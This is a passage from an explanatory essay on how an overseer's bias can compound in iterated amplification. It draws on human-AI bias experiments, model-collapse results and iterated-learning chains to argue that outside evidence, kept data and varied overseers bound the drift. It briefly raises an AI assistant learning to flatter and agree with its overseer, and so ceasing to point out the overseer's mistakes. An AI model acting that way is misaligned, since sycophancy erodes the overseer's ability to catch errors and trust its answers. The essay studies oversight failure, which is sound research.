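The experiment also provides some evidence of self-correction. Participants who worked alone started with a slight bias towards "more sad", which disappeared after the first block or so. Working with the biased network brought the bias back and made it stronger. This suggests that people can correct a bias by themselves, and that a biased assistant can undo the correction.

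Measured as distance from an even split, the bias was 3.1 points in the first group, 15.3 in the network and 11.4 in the last block of the final group. Training multiplied the bias by about five, and the final participants took on about three-quarters of the network's bias, so one turn of the loop multiplied it by 3.7. That factor would not stay constant over further turns. The researchers did not train a second network, but it could not have multiplied the bias by five again, because the bias can't exceed 50 points. The final participants also started without a measurable bias of their own, whereas an overseer in iterated amplification might well have one.

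In a second experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. They worked with three simple programs: an accurate one, a noisy one, and a biased one whose estimates were about 25 points too high. Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the program's. Their average bias was 0.6 points when they worked alone and 2.7 with the biased program. Another 50 participants worked only with the biased program for five blocks and developed a bias of 5.0 points, about a fifth of the program's.

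The accurate program reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An assistant can therefore improve an overseer's judgment through the same kind of learning that makes it worse. But participants believed the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, when the two effects were equally large by Glickman and Sharot's measures. This counts against the first condition for self-correction, because an overseer who underestimates an assistant's influence has less reason to look for it.

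The researchers found a similar shift with a commercial image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 32.4 per cent of trials before seeing these images and in 38.2 per cent afterwards. A control group, which saw abstract patterns instead, showed no such increase.

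All of these tasks called for quick impressions. Christiano's argument is about an overseer who has time to reflect and wants to find mistakes, and the participants had little opportunity to do either. Glickman and Sharot also don't know how long the learned bias lasts. The results are more directly relevant to the thousands of routine decisions H makes while reading answers from X.

An assistant's tone may also influence an overseer. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering, agreeable answers made users trust and depend on AI models more. If X learned to agree with H, H might rely on X more just when X had stopped pointing out H's mistakes.

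### More time and online research

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave people more time and better tools. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. Participants read a long answer by GPT-4 and could check its claims online. GPT-4 also gave half of them research questions whose answers could help them decide whether its argument was right.

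The guidance gave no overall advantage. In both groups, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. The researchers suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A person who has just read a persuasive case for answer A may search for evidence that supports A. The freelancers could look up facts that neither they nor the model had supplied, but this alone did not stop them from becoming more confident in wrong answers.

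In an earlier, seemingly more encouraging experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, participants who ended up with the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average) than those who ended up with the wrong one (5.6). Accuracy was highest when participants didn't consult the model at all.

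Recchia and colleagues think that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This would look like successful oversight because the team could outscore both the person and the model. Suppose a person knows 40 per cent of the answers for certain, and the model is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. The team then scores 40 per cent plus 70 per cent of the remaining 60, or 82 per cent. That is more than either would score alone, although the person never caught an error on a question they couldn't have answered alone. If the model improves until it correctly answers every question the person can, the team scores exactly what the model would score without the person.

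The analysis doesn't prove that this happened, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern did recur in a replication with a stronger model. It was absent in a second task about long stories, where the strategy would have been useless because participants didn't have time to read the stories and so rarely knew the answer.

In a preliminary study, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people talk with GPT-3.5 about similar two-choice questions. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, and people with its help were right 69 per cent of the time. People who also saw model-written arguments for both answers reached 73 per cent, which did not differ significantly from the model's score. The researchers stress that they tested only simple forms of assistance and that their results are limited evidence about more elaborate ones, such as debates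 over several turns.

As the questions in iterated amplification get harder, H can answer fewer of them from knowledge and eventually just defers to X. H would still split each question and combine the subanswers, but would have little basis for rejecting one that X and its copies all support.

### Measuring the overseer's deviations

If overseers can't be relied on to notice their biases, developers could try to estimate those biases themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes modelling how human overseers deviate from the judgments they ought to give, and correcting the training signal to compensate. For example, if overseers are known to underestimate maintenance costs by 20 per cent, developers can divide their estimates by 0.8 before training the model on them.

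In the simple model, this reduces c but not the gain, so a bias that grows without limit would still grow without limit, starting from a smaller value. The estimate could also go out of date. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment changed their judgments considerably within 300 trials, so developers would have to keep measuring the overseers as X changes. Any such model also needs cases where someone knows the right judgment.

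The May 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues is about tasks where nobody has a known answer to check against. Its warning that reviewers will miss systematic errors in automated alignment research holds even if the AI agents aren't trying to deceive anyone, and it would also apply to modelling overseers' deviations if developers handed that work to AI agents. A reviewer could compare the corrected maintenance estimates with a city's bills, but would have no similar record for judging whether a new AI system is safe.

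## How outside evidence limits the drift

If neither the overseer nor the copies of X can see a bias, only outside evidence can correct it. Outside evidence is information that enters a round from neither the model nor the overseer's judgment, such as a city's maintenance bills, a program's test results or a machine-checked proof. It can contradict the overseer and every copy of X at once.

Suppose that a share α of the training signal in each round is unbiased outside evidence, and the loop supplies the rest. The simple model of compounding then becomes

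b(t+1) = (1 − α)(g·b(t) + c).

The gain falls from g to (1 − α)g, and the bias that each round adds falls from c to (1 − α)c. Growth stops once α exceeds 1 − 1/g, and the bias then settles at

(1 − α)c / (1 − (1 − α)g).

With g = 1.05, the threshold is about 4.8 per cent. The table gives the calculated bias for c = 1, starting from no bias.

| Share of outside evidence | After 20 rounds | In the long run |
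|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33 | grows ever faster |
| 4% | 21 | grows ever faster |
| 5% | 19 | settles at 380 |
| 10% | 11 | settles at 16 |
| 20% | 4.8 | settles at 5 |
| 50% | 1.1 | settles at 1.1 |

A small share of outside evidence is enough to bound the drift, but the bound can be very high. Even when half of the signal comes from outside, the remaining bias is about as large as the bias one round adds. A higher gain raises the share of outside evidence, α, needed to bound the drift. With the forgetful overseer's gain of 2, α would have to exceed 50 per cent.

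The formula assumes the evidence concerns the same kind of question as the bias. Bills for bus lines, for example, are weak evidence about trams. The formula also assumes X averages the signals it receives. If X instead always gives the most likely answer, a minority of correct labels has no effect when all the other labels give the same wrong answer.

### Keeping old data

Developers often have data from before the loop began. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared loops that add each new batch to the old data with loops that replace all training data in every round.

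They analysed linear regression with d coefficients, T new examples per round and label noise of variance σ². If each batch replaces the last, the expected squared error after n rounds is

(σ²d / (T − d − 1))·n.

If the data accumulate, it is

(σ²d / (T − d − 1))·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It stays small because the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the data, so its noise has 1/i of the effect on the model, and 1/i² after squaring. *Context Collapse* extends the result to loops that draw new inputs in every round, and shows that it holds for almost every individual chain as well as on average.

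In this analysis, the noise averages to zero. If a systematic bias instead shifts the labels by the same amount in the same direction in every batch, including the first, the same algebra gives a total shift after n batches of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times that amount. This sum grows without limit as n increases. The table compares the two kinds of error, in multiples of their size after the first round.

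| Rounds | Squared random error, data replaced | Squared random error, data kept | Bias, data replaced | Bias, data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 100 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.64 | 1,000 | 7.5 |

Keeping old data greatly slows the drift from a constant bias but does not stop it. It also helps only with questions the old data cover. In the permutation puzzle, the forgetful overseer's larger shortfalls appeared on longer problems that no earlier round had included, so old answers could not have diluted them.

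Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Replacing the old data with synthetic data raised the error on real text in every setting, while adding synthetic data to the old data kept the error level or lowered it. Dataset size did not explain the difference, because models still got worse when the replacement set was as large as the accumulated one. In an image model trained on faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulation. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender but seemed to lose minor ones such as glasses.

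Other researchers dispute how much accumulation helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites findings of collapse even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and arguments that accumulation only delays collapse. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) partly reconciles these views. In its model, with batches of equal size, the error eventually rises in every round, but towards a finite limit of at most 1 + π²/6 (about 2.64) times the initial error. This counts as collapse only under the broader definitions of the term.

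Accumulation can also fail earlier in the pipeline. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies systems that first select which variables to use and then fit a model to them. If the selection drops a variable that matters, keeping old data for the second step doesn't restore it. An overseer who never asks about maintenance would cause a similar loss, no matter how many old answers the training set contained.

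### How much real data a loop needs

Real data can stabilise a loop even if developers reuse the same examples every time. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, analysed a model that retrains in each round on a fixed real dataset plus λ generated examples for every real one. They proved that the loop returns to the best available model if it starts close enough to it and

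λ(1 + Lε/a) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of that design, while L and a describe the shape of the training objective. Even if ε is zero, λ must be below one half, so more than two-thirds of the data must be real. If ε is zero and λ is a quarter, for example, each round leaves at most about a third of the remaining distance.

This condition guarantees stability, but Bertrand and colleagues did not show that it is necessary. In their experiments, one image generator stayed stable on CIFAR-10 at every mixture they tried, up to equal amounts of real and generated data. It stayed stable on a dataset of faces only when λ was below about one half. The loop can do no better than the best model of the real data. If a biased overseer labelled those data, a stable loop would preserve the overseer's bias.

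Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied accumulation with some new real data in every batch. Their model estimates a bell curve and cannot tell real examples from generated ones. They proved that it converges to the truth exactly when the following sum over all rounds is infinite:

Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of all data).

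Any fixed share of real data satisfies this condition, however small. If every batch is the same size, the batch in round t makes up about 1/t of the data so far. The real share can then shrink in proportion to 1/log t and still meet the condition, but not in proportion to 1/√t.

The guarantee can be of little practical use, because convergence is slow when real data are scarce. Turgeman and Tirer found that the rate gets worse once generated data make up more than half of each batch. A simple estimate from their update rule is that halving an error inherited from the first batch requires the dataset to grow about fourfold if half of each new batch is real, a thousandfold if a tenth is real, and 10³⁰-fold if a hundredth is real.

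Their result also depends on the loop adding no bias of its own. Suppose it does, and a share α of each new batch is real. The average bias of the accumulated data stops changing only when a new batch has the same bias as the existing data, which means that

b = (1 − α)(g·b + c).

That is the same limit as in the first table, so keeping old data changes how long the bias takes to reach it, but not the limit itself.

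Real data may not keep a model stable if the model also learns from an unstable source. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* describes a model that trains partly on natural data and partly on the output of a group of models that learn only from one another. This model can collapse even when the share of natural data is large. If the group's bias grows without limit, the model's bias does too, even if only half of its data comes from the group. The same could happen in iterated amplification if developers checked X against real data but trained each new human predictor H' only on the output of the previous one.

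### Longer lessons

A chain can also keep what its first teacher knew without new outside evidence. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that chains of Bayesian learners, which otherwise drift to their prior, stop drifting if each learner receives slightly more data than the one before.

With lessons of fixed length, every learner has some chance of adopting the wrong hypothesis, and over an endless chain such a slip becomes certain. If the lessons grow, the chance can shrink quickly enough for the total over all learners to stay small. Suppose there are n hypotheses, and the first teacher's has a prior probability p. Every learner in the chain will hold that hypothesis with probability at least 1 − ε if learner t sees

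m_t = (4/D²)·ln(n·t/(ε·p))

examples. D measures how easily data distinguish the hypothesis from its nearest rival, on a scale from 0 to 1.

In the tram example, D² is 0.36. If the first teacher holds B, which has a prior probability of 0.3, and ε is 0.05, the formula gives 55 reports for the first learner, 80 for the tenth, 106 for the hundredth and 208 for the millionth. With these numbers of reports, at least 95 per cent of chains stay at B in every generation.

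Lessons must grow faster when learners are estimating a number, because there is always another value very close to the right one. For bell-shaped priors and noise, Chazelle and Wang's result requires lessons to grow slightly faster than t. If each learner can pick its teacher at random from all earlier ones, including the first, growth slightly faster than log t is enough. Access to old teachers therefore helps in a similar way to keeping old data.

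Longer lessons could be easy to produce in iterated amplification because models write most of the training answers. If developers stopped collecting decisions from H, longer lessons might preserve H's judgment through many generations of H'. But they would preserve H's mistakes equally well, because no step in the chain checks whether H was right.

### Learning from the world as well as from teachers

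The chains described by Griffiths and Kalish drift to the prior because learners get all their relevant information from one another. Perfors and Navarro (2011), in *Language evolution is shaped by the structure of the world*, also let learners see events in the world. Each learner sees a set of events and the words the previous learner used for them.

If a hypothesis only specifies which words go with which events, seeing the events without the words gives no reason to prefer one hypothesis over another. The chain then still converges to the prior. But a hypothesis may also imply that some events are more likely than others, in which case the events themselves are evidence. Perfors and Navarro show that the chain then converges approximately to

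Σ P(h | x)·Q(x),

where Q(x) is the true probability of the events x. This is the average of what learners would believe if they saw only the events, so it depends on both the prior and the world. The approximation requires each learner to see a representative sample of events.

The tram chain shows how much outside evidence can help. Suppose trams actually cost more, and each learner sees one report from its predecessor and some independent maintenance bills. Each bill points to the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The calculated long-run share of learners who wrongly believe that trams cost less falls from 70 per cent without bills to 50 per cent with one bill per learner and 12 per cent with five. Each learner needs new bills because its predecessor passes on only its conclusion.

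Perfors and Navarro tested the idea with chains of 20 people. Each person learned invented names for 36 squares that differed in size and shade, then named the squares for the next person. The first person in each chain learned a different random name for every square. One condition had a large gap between the small and large squares, another had a large gap between the dark and light squares, and a third had neither gap.

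By the end of the chains, the names mostly followed the gap. The researchers scored how well the final names matched a division by size or by shade, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

| Gap between squares | Match with size | Match with shade |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| In size | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| In shade | 0.07 | 0.70 |

This evidence is preliminary, as Perfors and Navarro acknowledge, because there were only two chains per condition. But it does show that people can learn structure from the world that their predecessors' words did not contain.

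### Several overseers

If outside evidence is scarce, developers could use overseers whose biases differ. Suppose each overseer has a shared bias of size s plus an individual bias that is as likely to be positive as negative and has a standard deviation of v. The typical bias of an average over n overseers is then

√(s² + v²/n).

With s = 3 and v = 4, one overseer has a typical bias of 5, four together have 3.6 and sixteen together have 3.2. More overseers of the same kind can never bring it below 3. In the simple model, variety among overseers lowers c but leaves the gain unchanged, so it can't stop a bias that is growing without limit.

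Averaging also requires the learner to treat the overseers' answers as a mixture. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, found that with a different kind of learner, one grammar takes over a mixed population. His simplest model has two grammars, h0 and h1, and teachers use the wrong form 5 per cent of the time. Each learner sees a few sentences, possibly from different teachers, and chooses one grammar by sampling from its posterior.

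Starting from an even split and a prior of 0.6 for h0, the share of learners with h0 settles as follows:

| Sentences per learner | One teacher | Several teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 82% |
| 3 | 60% | 98% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.8% |

The learner assumes that all its sentences come from a single grammar. If two sentences fit h0 and one fits h1, the evidence favours h0 by 19 to 1, because the sample would contain two errors under h1 and only one under h0. A 2-to-1 majority in the data becomes a much larger majority among learners, and the next generation receives a more lopsided sample. With more data, the majority grammar takes over faster, because each learner can tell more clearly which grammar is more common.

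Which view takes over depends on the starting shares. With three sentences per learner, h0 takes over if it starts above about 45 per cent, so a minority view can win if the prior favours it. If 45 per cent of a panel's overseers underrate maintenance costs, the final model could therefore always underrate them, provided that X treats the panel as one person and its prior also favours that view.

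Smith notes that the result might change for learners who know that their teachers may disagree. Developers could tell X which overseer gave each answer, or train it to predict the full distribution of answers. A calibrated model that samples its answers would also tend to reproduce the mix of overseers' answers rather than settle on one view.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Evidence from outside the loop is easiest to get for factual questions. Developers can run a program against tests, check a formal proof by machine or compare a forecast with a measurement. These methods don't depend on the overseer's opinion of the answer, although the overseer still decides which tests to run and which measurements count.

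The evidence also has to cover the step where the error occurs. The forgetful overseer's error was in how it combined the answers to the smallest questions, so having correct answers to those questions would not have helped.

Judgments of value are harder to check. Although a city can measure how much noise a tram line makes, no instrument can determine how much residents' quiet should count against shorter journeys. By Perfors and Navarro's reasoning, a hypothesis about that trade-off doesn't predict which events will occur, so observing more tram lines gives no reason to revise it. If the overseer gives noise less weight than they would endorse after full reflection, measurements alone won't reveal the error.

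Asking the same overseer for more labels is not a substitute. Suppose a share α of the signal now consists of new labels that H gives without help from X, and these labels have the same bias c that H adds in every round. The recurrence becomes

b(t+1) = (1 − α)·g·b(t) + c.

The new labels still reduce the gain, so they can stop the growth, but c stays the same. For g = 1.05 and c = 1, the bias settles at these levels:

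| Share of the signal | Unbiased outside evidence | New labels from the same overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 18 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

In small shares, outside evidence and H's labels work almost equally well, because both help mainly by slowing the bias's growth. In large shares, outside evidence nearly removes the bias, whereas H's labels never bring it below H's own. Overseers with different values could lower that limit where their biases cancel out, but they may also disagree, and the average of their views isn't necessarily right.

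Many practical questions combine facts and values, and iterated amplification can help to separate them. For example, whether a tram line is worth building depends on its cost, passenger numbers and noise, which a city can eventually measure, and on how to weigh them. Developers could check the factual subanswers against records and reserve human judgment for the weighing. But as the loop moves to harder questions, fewer subanswers will have records to check against. With a gain of 1.05, the bias would start growing again on any kind of question where the share of outside evidence fell below 4.8 per cent, even if the average share across all questions remained much higher.
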